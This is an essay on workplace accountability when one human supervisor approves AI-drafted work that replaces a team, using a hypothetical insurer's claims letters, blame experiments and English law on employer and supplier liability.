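# When one worker supervises AI that replaces several: who answers for errors, and how inconsistent output limits substitution

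## One supervisor in place of several workers

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. Firms now use it for office work that employees used to do from start to finish, such as writing reports, customer letters and code, and deciding insurance claims. Some of the output is wrong, so many firms have a person read it before it goes out. In some firms, one supervisor now checks, corrects and approves work that a whole team used to write. This raises the questions of who is responsible when an error gets through and how many workers one supervisor can replace.

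*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) splits work into execution, which is producing a first version of something, and evaluation, which is judging whether that version is correct and fit for use. A claims handler who writes her own letters does both, often at the same time. For example, she may notice while writing a letter that the policy excludes flood damage. When one supervisor and an AI replace several workers, the AI executes and the supervisor evaluates. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this layout a "sandwich", in which people decide what they want, machines do the work, and people verify the result and take responsibility for it. They expect the people in the last step to be few and overstretched.

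Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, draw on a panel of industry speakers in New Zealand to describe the supervisor's job. Staff who know how to prompt an AI tool generate reports and proposals, sometimes in fields they know little about, and send them to an expert. The expert fixes the errors, removes invented statements and gives final approval. Tate and Yang estimate that the author of a document once did about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that those shares have now roughly swapped. A senior manager at a multinational told them of a goal to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months, but was still looking for a way to do it.

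TechSpot retold an early case from a 2024 BBC report. An editor named Miller polished the articles of a company's writing team of more than sixty people. His bosses then had ChatGPT write the articles and fired most of the writers, and eventually Miller was the only human left. "All of a sudden I was just doing everyone's job," he said. He said the text needed more editing than human writing had, but always the same kinds of edits. His task was to make the articles sound human, and stilted prose is easier to spot than a wrong decision in a well-written insurance letter.

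### How it differs from assistance and from full automation

Companies tend to describe any such setup as keeping a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers several quite different jobs. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* lists three: AI that assists a person, AI that works alone but hands over at key moments, and AI whose finished work a person reviews. The supervisor does the last of these jobs in place of several colleagues. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives a finer scale, ranking the user's role from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Approver is the closest fit, but an approver in that scheme is involved only when the system fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission, whereas the supervisor approves everything. The paper leaves open how to keep approvals from becoming meaningless, a question that also applies to supervisors.

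The American insurer Allstate uses AI to assist its customer service agents. Its chief executive, Tom Wilson, said that 15,000 of them were using AI to write emails about claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025). The agents still check the emails for accuracy but no longer write them, the company's chief information officer said in an interview quoted in Tangermann's *Allstate Says Almost All Its Communications About Insurance Claims Are Done With AI Now*. InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says* gives a larger headcount of 23,000 representatives and about 50,000 messages a day. At roughly two messages per person per day, the representatives have plenty of time to read them.

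Workers who use AI as an assistant can end up supervising it without anyone announcing the change. Wilson said that the emails had not led him to fire anyone, but that he did need to hire fewer people. If a firm stops replacing those who leave, each remaining agent reads more. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern. AI usually takes over tasks rather than whole jobs, but a job can disappear later, once too few tasks are left for the human to fill it. One of the paper's examples is routine bookkeeping, where AI tools read invoices, reconcile bank statements and prepare tax returns, and the accountant largely just signs off the result.

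Under full automation, no one reviews the individual case. *You Know Who Really Hates AI?* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the insurer Lemonade had automated roughly 55% of its claims by the end of 2025, and that its chatbot took 96% of first reports. When software settles a claim from start to finish, an unhappy customer can complain only to the company.

### Ten claims handlers and 400 letters

A hypothetical insurer has ten claims handlers, who each work 40 hours a week and write 40 decision letters, spending 60 minutes on each. Together they send 400 letters a week, of which 2%, or eight, contain an error. The insurer then brings in AI to draft all 400. Nine handlers leave, and the tenth signs every letter. She still works 40 hours a week, so she has 6 minutes for each letter.

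Those 6 minutes have to cover more than reading a page. The old hour included going through the claim file and the policy, and now no human does that unless she does. Claims Journal (2026) quotes an insurance worker who complained of often having to spend 15–20 minutes correcting AI-generated mistakes. The worker doesn't say whether that was per claim, but if it was, one such correction would use up the time for about three letters.

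Real claims departments are already shrinking. Employment of claims adjusters, as American insurers call these handlers, fell by 21% between May 2025 and May 2026, and Taylor reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics named technology as a major factor in the decline. Claims Journal, covering a report by the jobs site Glassdoor, says that demand for senior adjusters has risen while entry-level postings have fallen by nearly half since early 2024. Glassdoor considers this consistent with experienced staff using AI to do what juniors did. None of these figures measures how many former colleagues' work each remaining adjuster now does.

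Suppose that in one of the 400 letters the insurer refuses to pay for burst-pipe damage that the policy covers. *Accountability* means having to explain an error and bear its consequences. The handler who signed the letter must answer the customer's complaint and the manager's questions. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise remedy it, which here means paying for the ruined floor. The two can fall on different parties, since the insurer may owe the money while the handler loses her job.

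*Accuracy* is the share of outputs that are right, so 392 correct letters out of 400 is an accuracy of 98%. *Consistency* is the extent to which a system gives the same result when it repeats the same task. If the insurer gives a consistent system the burst-pipe claim on five different mornings, it gets the same decision each time, even if that decision is wrong.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an AI system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often at random. The difference matters a great deal to the handler. Two drafting systems might each get eight letters in 400 wrong. If one system's errors are in every letter about subsidence and nowhere else, the handler can write those letters herself once somebody has noticed the pattern. The other system's eight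 errors could be in any of the letters, and where they fall will change from week to week.

She would like that second system to be *predictable*, so that she could tell which outputs are wrong, either in advance or from the system's own confidence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reduces this to whether the system is correct when it is confident. If the eight bad letters reliably came with low confidence scores, she would know which letters to check.

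Failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. A *signalled fault* is an obvious failure, as when a loom stops because a thread has broken. In the claims office, the AI might produce an error message instead of a letter because it could not open the customer's file. A *silent error* is a wrong output that looks right, so only checking will find it. The burst-pipe refusal is a silent error. It has the right name and layout, and a firm reference to a clause that doesn't apply. Adjusters already deal with such errors. A consultant told Taylor that a smudge on an attorney's document can lead the AI to invent a detail, which can lead to a wrong payout. An *escaped error* is a silent error that the supervisor misses and that reaches the customer.

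Finally, the *substitution ratio* is the number of former workers whose output one supervisor can release at an acceptable quality. The insurer is counting on a ratio of ten. If "acceptable" means no worse than before, the handler has to keep errors in the letters she sends at or below 2%. If she can do that for at most 120 letters a week, the ratio is three, regardless of how many people the insurer has let go.

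### An argument for a limit

There is a simple argument that the ratio must have a ceiling:

1. Someone must answer for each output.
2. Whoever answers for an output must be able to check it.
3. A supervisor must check inconsistent output item by item.
4. Checking takes time, and that time does not shrink as production gets cheaper.
5. So one person can replace only a limited number of workers.

People dispute every one of these steps.

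Tate and Yang give the usual reason for the first, which is that an AI tool is legally property, not a person, so it cannot owe anyone a duty and humans end up accountable. Gan likewise assumes, without trying to prove it, that firms cannot fully delegate certification and liability, so in Gan's model humans still do some of the evaluation however capable AI becomes. The dispute is mostly over the words "someone" and "each". Lemonade can answer as a company for the claims its software settles, without any employee answering for a particular one. Catalini and colleagues expect an industry to develop around insuring the results of AI work. A firm could then pay for the bad letters out of a fund instead of having someone sign all 400.

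The second step is a claim about what is fair or sensible, and practice often departs from it. Ahmad Jackson, an adjuster whom Taylor interviewed, unknowingly passed errors from AI summaries to claimants and their attorneys, who directed their anger at him. He had to answer for the summaries whether or not he'd had a real chance to check them. Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight, says in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is watching it, and that this trust is misplaced if the human cannot oversee it effectively. An opponent could reply that answering for unchecked work is normal in any large organisation, as when an insurer's directors answer for thousands of letters they never read.

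The third step assumes that if errors can turn up anywhere, the supervisor has to look everywhere. George Lee of Goldman Sachs told Axios that the bank uses human "checkers" because of "the probabilistic nature of the technology". But it uses them especially for sensitive work, which suggests lighter checks elsewhere. The main objection is that the supervisor could check less if errors were predictable. Rabanser and colleagues note that trustworthy confidence scores would let users decide when to act on an output, when to verify it and when to pass it to someone else. The claims handler could then read the 40 letters that the AI was unsure about and sign the other 360. But even a perfectly consistent system may be consistently wrong, so somebody has to check enough of its output to find out.

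Catalini and colleagues make the fullest case for the fourth step. They argue that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and attention. Tate and Yang give the example of a 50-page report that takes 15–30 minutes to generate and hours to review. Critics answer that machines can do some of the checking too. In Gan's model, a share of checks is purely mechanical, and if that share reached 100%, a surge in output would put no strain on human checkers. In the claims office, a program could compare the sum in every letter with the payment record almost instantly, though a person might still have to decide whether a leak was sudden or gradual. Catalini and colleagues see promise in tools that condense what an AI system did into something an expert can review quickly. They are much warier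 of using one AI to check another, since the two may share blind spots.

Someone who accepts the first four steps can still object that the fifth establishes very little, because "limited" could mean two or two hundred. A limit of two would keep half of the ten handlers in work, but a limit of two hundred would protect none of them. The conclusion also assumes that the firm maintains its quality standard and keeps checking. Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm can gain by using unverified output while other people carry much of the risk. Tate and Yang describe reviewers who sometimes just "let it go" because the material arrives faster than they can read it.

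## How responsibility shifts when a team becomes one supervisor

Each of the hypothetical insurer's ten claims handlers used to answer for an average of 0.8 wrong letters a week, at an error rate of 2%. Suppose one handler remains to supervise an AI, and 2% of the letters they send out are still wrong. Eight customers would still get a wrong letter each week, but the supervisor would answer for all eight letters, even though she wrote none of them.

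If errors fall at random, a handler who sent 40 letters a week had a 45% chance of getting through the week without one. For a supervisor who signs 400, the chance is about 0.03%, or one error-free week in roughly 60 years. Whether that hurts her depends on whether the insurer judges staff by error rate, which is the same for her as for her former colleagues, or by number of complaints, which is ten times higher. If one wrong letter in four leads to a complaint, each of the ten handlers drew one about every five weeks, whereas she draws two a week. A manager who gives a warning after six complaints in a quarter would rarely have warned any of the ten, but would have to warn her in about the third week.

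Her misunderstandings also affect more letters. When one of the ten handlers misread the subsidence clause, only that handler's subsidence letters were at risk. If the supervisor misreads it, she may approve the AI's mistakes about subsidence in every letter the insurer sends.

*Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes its title from a report by the consultancy Accenture and the Wharton business school. In one sense accountability does scale, since a person can sign 400 letters almost as easily as 40. The difficulty is explaining and defending each one afterwards.

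### The author's knowledge and the colleagues

A handler who wrote a refusal herself remembers some of how she reached the decision. She may recall that the plumber's invoice arrived late, or that she hesitated between two clauses and asked the customer about the date of the leak. If the customer complains, she can explain her decision and has a fair idea of where she might have gone wrong. The supervisor has only the finished letter and the file. She can ask the AI for its reasons, but it may give a plausible justification that has little to do with how it produced the decision.

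Some workers already have to give this kind of secondhand explanation. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes an interview study of 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. AI systems acted as "arbiters", and the workers then had to explain and defend the systems' decisions. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, but they show that explaining a decision can become a separate job from making it.

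The ten handlers also caught some of each other's mistakes by chance, when they opened a half-finished file while covering a colleague's holiday or took a call from a customer to whom a colleague had written. When a new handler asked a basic question about the flood exclusion, the others found out that they had been applying it differently from one another. After nine of the handlers leave, nobody but the supervisor has a reason to open the file, so the next person to read the letter critically is the customer.

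### Control and knowledge at 60, 10 and 1 minutes a letter

Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for a bad outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who in the *Nicomachean Ethics* excused some acts done under compulsion or through ignorance. But ignorance does not always excuse, because sometimes the person should have known better. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who harms a baby with an outdated treatment because he hasn't kept up with his medical journal.

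Whether the supervisor meets these conditions depends a lot on how long she has for each letter. In a 40-hour week, she can spend 60 minutes on each of 40 letters, 10 minutes on each of 240, or one minute on each of 2,400.

With 60 minutes, she can read the claim file and the policy, reach her own decision and compare it with the AI's. If she then signs the wrongful burst-pipe refusal, she is as responsible for it as if she had written it, because she had the evidence, the time and the power to change it. But at that pace she handles no more letters than one of the old handlers did, so the insurer has saved nothing by using AI.

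With 10 minutes per letter, whether she should answer for an error depends on the error. She can read the letter, look up the clause it cites and open one or two documents. If the letter misquotes the clause or gets the customer's excess wrong, she could have caught it and can fairly take the blame. Responsibility for the burst-pipe refusal is harder to assign. The clause might exclude gradual leaks, and the letter might quote it perfectly, while a photograph on page 30 of the file shows that the pipe burst suddenly. She had the power to reject the letter, but she would have known to do so only if she had picked that page out of the file.

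With one minute per letter, she can do little more than read. Adults read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute, according to a review of reading studies by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert (2019), so a minute is enough to read a short letter once. The software may still have a "reject" button, which formally gives her control, but she can't tell when to press it unless the letter is visibly odd.

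An opponent could say that she's still to blame, because she knew she wasn't really checking. At a 2% error rate, about 48 of the 2,400 letters are wrong, and she can work that out. That would make her like Smith's doctor, whose fault came before the harm. This is partly right. If she tells customers that she has reviewed their claims, she is responsible for saying something untrue. If she could have told her manager that the pace was impossible and kept quiet, she is partly responsible for that too. But these are different faults from wrongly refusing to pay for a burst pipe, and they are less serious if she would have lost her job for complaining.

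Her manager may never have seen the burst-pipe letter, but chose the number of letters and can foresee roughly how many will be wrong. The manager therefore meets both conditions for responsibility for the *rate* of escaped errors, even though the supervisor's name is on each of them.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". Many officials contribute to a government decision in many ways, so it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected placing the responsibility on whoever stands highest in the hierarchy, because that person may have had no part in the decision. He also rejected spreading it over the whole group, because that ignores how much the members' contributions differed. He preferred to ask whether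 each official's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

Replacing ten handlers with one supervisor does little to solve this problem, because the nine who leave had mostly worked on separate letters. The burst-pipe refusal used to involve one handler and perhaps a surveyor and a team leader. Now it involves the company that trained the AI model, the supplier that turned it into a claims product, whoever at the insurer loaded the policy wordings, the manager who set the pace and the supervisor who signed. Several of them work for different companies and have never met. Under Thompson's test, most of them would probably bear some responsibility, and the supervisor's share would shrink as she gets less time for each letter.

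Managers nonetheless have a practical reason to name someone. A customer with a ruined floor needs to know whom to call, and work that is "the team's" responsibility is easily neglected. SmarterArticles notes that management guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, now recommends a named human owner, but objects that the person the organisation calls may not have been in control. Naming an owner may shift blame to the nearest employee, who signed off on a system they did not design and cannot fully inspect.

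With many hands, it is hard to divide the blame between several candidates, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there may be no suitable candidate at all. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, because they decide how it behaves. Matthias argued that neither can fully predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, so nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible for it.

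A supervisor with enough time closes this gap, because the AI's draft has no effect until she understands it and decides to send it. If she has only one minute, she can't predict which letters will be wrong any better than the manufacturer can, and she can't find out before she signs, so the gap remains.

The gap is probably also narrower than Matthias thought, at least in a claims office. The insurer can't foresee that the AI will get this customer's burst pipe wrong, but it can measure the error rate and so foresee about eight wrong letters a week. Someone who knowingly uses an unpredictable thing can be responsible for the choice to use it, as the keeper of a dangerous dog is. SmarterArticles mentions a Harvard group that wants to classify AI agents the way medieval English law classified animals, with separate categories for dogs, foxes and wolves. Whoever controls an agent would then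 be liable for it. In the claims office, the managers who bought the system and set the pace have more control than the supervisor does.

### The moral crumple zone and the accountability sink

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human operator with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. She calls this a *moral crumple zone* because the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact of a crash. Elish says this can happen by accident or by design.

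One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but a light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and made it worse, and much of the public discussion was about their mistakes. Another case is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. The speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. The operators did make errors in both cases, but Elish objects that blaming them draws attention away from the people who designed the controls and left humans to deal with the hardest moments.

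Unlike a pilot, the claims supervisor gets no alarm. The burst-pipe refusal is a silent error, so nothing alerts her that this letter needs her judgement.

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, an economist and former bank analyst, describes *accountability sinks*, arrangements in which nobody who could change a decision has to answer for it. In one of his examples, an airline passenger who has lost a seat argues with the employee at the gate. The employee is following a policy and has no power to depart from it, and the people who wrote the policy won't hear the argument. Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. An accountability sink cuts off the people affected by a decision from the people who control the system.

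Elish is therefore worried that people are blamed for more than they controlled, while Davies worries more that an organisation stops learning when the results of its decisions no longer reach the people who make them. If an insurer tells the burst-pipe customer that the computer has decided and that no employee can reopen the case, it has created an accountability sink without a crumple zone, because only the customer suffers for the error.

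The supervisor's job can be both at once. Suppose the insurer apologises to the customer, pays for the floor and reprimands the supervisor for carelessness. She has taken the blame, as in Elish's cases. Her manager records the mistake as human error and leaves the pace at 400 letters a week, so the complaint hasn't affected the decision that led to it. This is the problem Davies describes, and it makes another wrong letter more likely.

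### Doctorow's radiologist

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow applies Davies's term to AI supervision in *The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a lecture he posted on his site *Pluralistic* in December 2025. He first describes a use of AI that he would welcome, in which a hospital buys an AI tool to give a second opinion on X-rays. When the tool flags a tumour that a radiologist has missed, the radiologist takes another look. Each radiologist might then read only 98 X-rays a day instead of about 100. The hospital pays more per X-ray and finds more tumours.

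Doctorow imagines AI companies promising hospitals savings, because he doesn't think investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI to make radiology more expensive. In this pitch, a hospital dismisses nine-tenths of its radiologists, saves $20 million a year and pays half of that to the AI company. The remaining radiologists check and sign the AI's diagnoses, working too fast for any human to stay alert, and they are at fault if the AI misses a tumour. Doctorow concludes that their real job is to take the blame. Such a radiologist is first of all a moral crumple zone, and becomes part of an accountability sink if blaming them also keeps the complaint away from the executives who agreed to the deal.

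The two arrangements might use the same software, but they differ in who looks first, how many people the hospital keeps and how it uses their time. In the arrangement Doctorow likes, the radiologist forms a judgement before the AI can influence it, and the patient gets a second look if the two disagree. In the other, every disagreement takes up time that the hospital has already counted as savings. Dismissing nine in ten radiologists gives the same ratio as at the hypothetical insurer.

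His argument makes a stronger claim about motives than it needs to. A hospital could sincerely believe that one radiologist can do the checking, and the radiologist would be just as badly placed. Not every buyer of AI has to cut staff to make it pay, either, because a hospital with a long waiting list could keep all its radiologists and read more scans. Still, an employer's practices can show whether it wants the work checked or only wants someone to blame. If it wants the work checked, it will plant known errors to see how many the reviewer finds, and will slow the flow when too many get past. An employer that only wants someone to blame has no reason to measure any of this and might prefer not to have the figures.

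### When a signature is fair

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that there is nothing wrong with a person answering for work that someone else prepared. Senior lawyers sign documents that juniors drafted, and engineers put their seal on drawings they didn't draw. We don't call them crumple zones, because they have a title, good pay and the authority to refuse, and they took the job knowing that signing makes them responsible. On this view, a named AI supervisor is a professional with an unusual assistant, and removing the role would leave customers worse off.

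The reply is right in principle that holding someone responsible is unfair if they lack control but fair if they have been given it. However, the professions it relies on limit what their members may sign. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, forbids engineers to sign plans that were not prepared under their direction and control. Even a well-paid engineer breaks that rule by sealing whatever plans arrive.

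A similar rule would let the claims supervisor refuse a letter without asking anyone, hold back unread letters when she runs out of time, and get the supplier to correct recurring faults. The easiest way to find out whether she has these powers is to see what happens when she uses them. If she signs 120 letters in a week and sends the other 280 back unread, a manager who takes her role seriously will hire someone or accept the delay. If the manager tells her to work faster, she can be blamed for errors as a professional would be, but she lacks the authority to prevent them. A higher salary might compensate her for that risk, but it wouldn't help the customer with the ruined floor.

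Training also matters, and managers and their staff disagree about whether it is adequate. Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) reports a survey by Wharton and the research firm GBK Collective of 1,416 leaders and employees at large American companies. It found that 78% of leaders believed employees got adequate AI training, while only 56% of entry- and mid-level employees agreed. A manager who thinks the supervisor has been properly trained will be quicker to see a missed error as carelessness.

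Some defenders of blaming the supervisor also argue that accountability makes people check more carefully. Experiments could test this, but they wouldn't settle whether the blame is fair when careful checking was impossible.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Besides what philosophers say about who ought to be blamed for an error, a supervisor needs to know who is likely to be blamed. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments on this question, with 1,801 participants. Everyone read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. For some participants both members were human, and for the others one was an AI system. An audit then found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing in the story indicated which member had caused it.

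Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number put more of it on one particular person. In some versions that person was the participant, who imagined being on the team, and in others it was an employee in the story.

| Experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues | Participants | Human's share with a human colleague | Human's share with an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
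| 1: discrimination, judging oneself | 302 | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: falsified client finances, judging another | 602 in both versions | 51.4 | 64.6 or 65.6 | 13 or 14 |
| 2: wrong file numbers, judging another | as above | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| 3: irresponsible lending, judging oneself | 296 | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| 4: discrimination, judging another | 601 in both versions | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
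| 4: discrimination, judging oneself | as above | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the human more of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI, typically about 10 points more. They did so even when judging themselves, although people usually like to shift blame elsewhere. It made little difference whether the team had falsified a client's finances or merely mixed up file numbers and caused some overtime. (The paper gives two averages, one point apart, for the falsified finances.)

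The researchers think this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose what it does, so they look to the human as the one who could have acted differently. They measured this perception in the second experiment, and it accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of the average effect. They also tested whether the effect arose because working with AI threatens people's sense of self-worth or because people think AI has less of a mind, but neither explanation accounted for it.

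The averages don't show how much people disagreed. In the second experiment, when both team members were human, most answers were fairly close to the middle, as one would expect with no evidence against either. When one was an AI, the answers were about twice as spread out in the version with falsified finances. A supervisor therefore can't predict her share of the blame, because some people will put nearly all of it on her and others will put most of it on the machine.

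The events and the bank were imagined, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis plan. Participants could not use the slider to blame the manager who had set up the team, the supplier or the bank, so any blame they took off the AI had to go to the human. The human was a teammate who had not formally approved the AI's work. Signing off on it would probably raise the human's share of the blame, but Nyilasy and colleagues list rules requiring human approval among the things researchers have yet to test.

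An experiment with real money found a much smaller difference. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), 60 people chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a climate charity. Some had first read advice, written by a person or by the AI model GPT-4, that encouraged one choice or the other. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the person being punished. The points were worth money to both groups.

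The judges spent an average of 5.4 points punishing a selfish choice someone made without advice. If the person had followed selfish advice, the judges spent 4.3, about a fifth less. It made no difference whether the advice came from a human or the AI. If the person had been selfish despite advice to be generous, the judges spent 6.1.

Leib and colleagues also asked the judges to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. The judges assigned about 2 points more responsibility, out of 100, to people who had followed selfish AI advice than to people who had followed selfish human advice. The researchers treated this part as exploratory, and the difference didn't show up in what the judges were willing to pay for.

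This result is mildly encouraging for the claims supervisor. "The AI told me to" seems to help a little as an excuse, about as much as "my colleague told me to". But her case differs from the experiment, because the participants knew they were taking money from a charity, while she didn't know the letter was wrong. The judges also had no way to punish the adviser. Given the choice in her case, they might be angrier with the insurer than with her.

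### Surveys, and AI "employees"

Many people blame someone further up when they can. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports that workers blame leaders and safety teams, not employees, when safety documents that an AI wrote and nobody reviewed lead to an injury. The managers' failure is easy to see because the documents had no reviewer. If a supervisor had signed them, the managers could have blamed the supervisor. In 2025, for example, a freelance writer took much of the public blame when the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed his AI-assisted summer reading list, which included books that didn't exist.

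There is little agreement within companies about who is responsible for AI errors. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, found that studies variously pointed to the chief technology officer, the supplier, the board or someone else. Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, reported on a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be held responsible as companies gave AI systems more autonomy. In the survey of 1,416 leaders and employees presented in Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), 67% said they used AI agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17% let the agents act autonomously, according to Business Wire. So in most of these companies a human is still involved and could be blamed for errors.

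When MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG asked a panel of experts in September 2026, 72% agreed that governance will fail if it treats AI agents as autonomous decision makers, SmarterArticles reports. One panellist, the software executive Amit Shah, said that describing agents this way allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary".

Some companies go further and give the agent a job title. Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, reports that more of them are putting AI agents on the organisation chart, and that new research has found a drawback. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* describes experimental results on managers who reviewed AI-produced documents. Those who thought the documents came from an "AI employee" were 44% more likely to pass them on for additional review instead of checking them personally. That is a relative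 increase, so its importance depends on how many managers pass work on otherwise. One participant described colleagues who blamed errors on an AI system called Kevin, as if nobody had chosen to use it.

This seems to contradict the finding that people put more responsibility on a human whose teammate is an AI, but the two studies measured different things. Nyilasy and colleagues asked people to assign blame after something had gone wrong, while the managers were deciding how to handle a document before anything had happened. The label may also matter. A name and a job title can make a system seem freer to make its own choices, and people in the loan experiments gave the AI less responsibility partly because they saw it as constrained.

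Two researchers on the "AI employee" project don't think the label changes who is responsible. Kropp of BCG told Fortune (2026) that "some human person has to be responsible for that process", and Wiles told PYMNTS's readers that every agent has a human owner who will answer for its mistakes. Neither statement establishes who that person should be. The managers in the experiment could at least send a doubtful document to someone else for review. The claims supervisor used to have nine colleagues who could have reviewed it, but now she can only send it to the manager who set the pace.

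## Who is answerable in law: worker, employer or supplier

Suppose it costs £3,000 to replace the floor that the burst pipe ruined. The law deals separately with the customer's claim, the supervisor's job and the AI supplier's contract. The rules below come mostly from English law, but many other countries have similar ones.

### What the insurer owes the customer

The customer's simplest claim is for breach of contract. The policy covers burst pipes, so the insurer owes the £3,000 whether a person or the AI wrote the letter. The supervisor isn't a party to the policy and owes nothing under it. Since 2017, English law has also let customers claim damages if an insurer takes unreasonably long to pay. The insurer can defend itself by showing that it had reasonable grounds to dispute the claim, which will be difficult if nobody opened the photograph of the burst pipe on page 30 of the file.

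*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It matters when someone has no contract to rely on. Suppose the supervisor approves a letter telling the customer that it is safe to turn the electricity back on, and a visitor to the flooded kitchen gets a shock. The visitor can sue the insurer for the supervisor's carelessness. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, controls it, and is better able to pay than the employee.

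This rule works less well when an AI wrote the letter, because an AI system is not a legal person and its owner can't be vicariously liable for it. The visitor has to show that a human was careless, and the supervisor may have done everything she could in the six minutes she had. The visitor could argue instead that the insurer was negligent in giving the supervisor so little time. The court would then look at the manager's staffing decisions as well as how the supervisor read one letter.

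In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's error. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother died, and the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website said that the discount was not available after travel. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case because the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website, found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. It saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the website against another.

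The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to the claims office. If Air Canada had employed someone to approve the chatbot's messages, it would have owed Moffatt the same amount.

### What the insurer can do to the supervisor

In principle, an English employer that has paid compensation for an employee's carelessness can recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father, then sued the son in the company's name, and the House of Lords ruled for the company by three votes to two. After an outcry, insurers agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or deliberately misbehaved. Many countries also restrict deductions from wages, which mill owners once used to charge weavers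 for faulty cloth.

The supervisor is much more likely to get a warning or lose her job. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026) quotes employment lawyer Vanessa Lapointe, who says employers should treat AI like any other work tool. In her view, an employer can discipline someone who had training and a clear policy but copied an invented fact into a client message without checking it. She distinguishes this from an employee who followed the policy, used judgement, double-checked and still made a mistake.

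This distinction is sensible if the employee had time to double-check. Lapointe recommends that AI policies require human review before anyone acts on AI output. If the insurer's policy requires the supervisor to compare every letter with the claim file, she can't comply at six minutes a letter, and her employer has grounds to discipline her for almost any error. After losing her job, she might persuade an employment tribunal that the dismissal was unfair, especially if she had complained about the pace in writing.

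In an IBM survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of human resources, 43% of the employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. Where the head of human resources shared responsibility for choosing which decisions stay with humans, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding the AI, compared with 43% where human resources only gave advice. Those companies may differ in other ways too, so the survey can't show that involving human resources makes people feel safer.

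### What the supplier owes

The insurer might try to recover the £3,000 from the company that sold it the AI, but suppliers' standard contracts usually make this difficult. Under OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, users must check output for accuracy, using human review where appropriate, and OpenAI's liability is limited to the fees from the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. Its business terms of that period also capped liability at 12 months' fees. Several large suppliers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over AI output, but not against claims over a wrong decision about a pipe.

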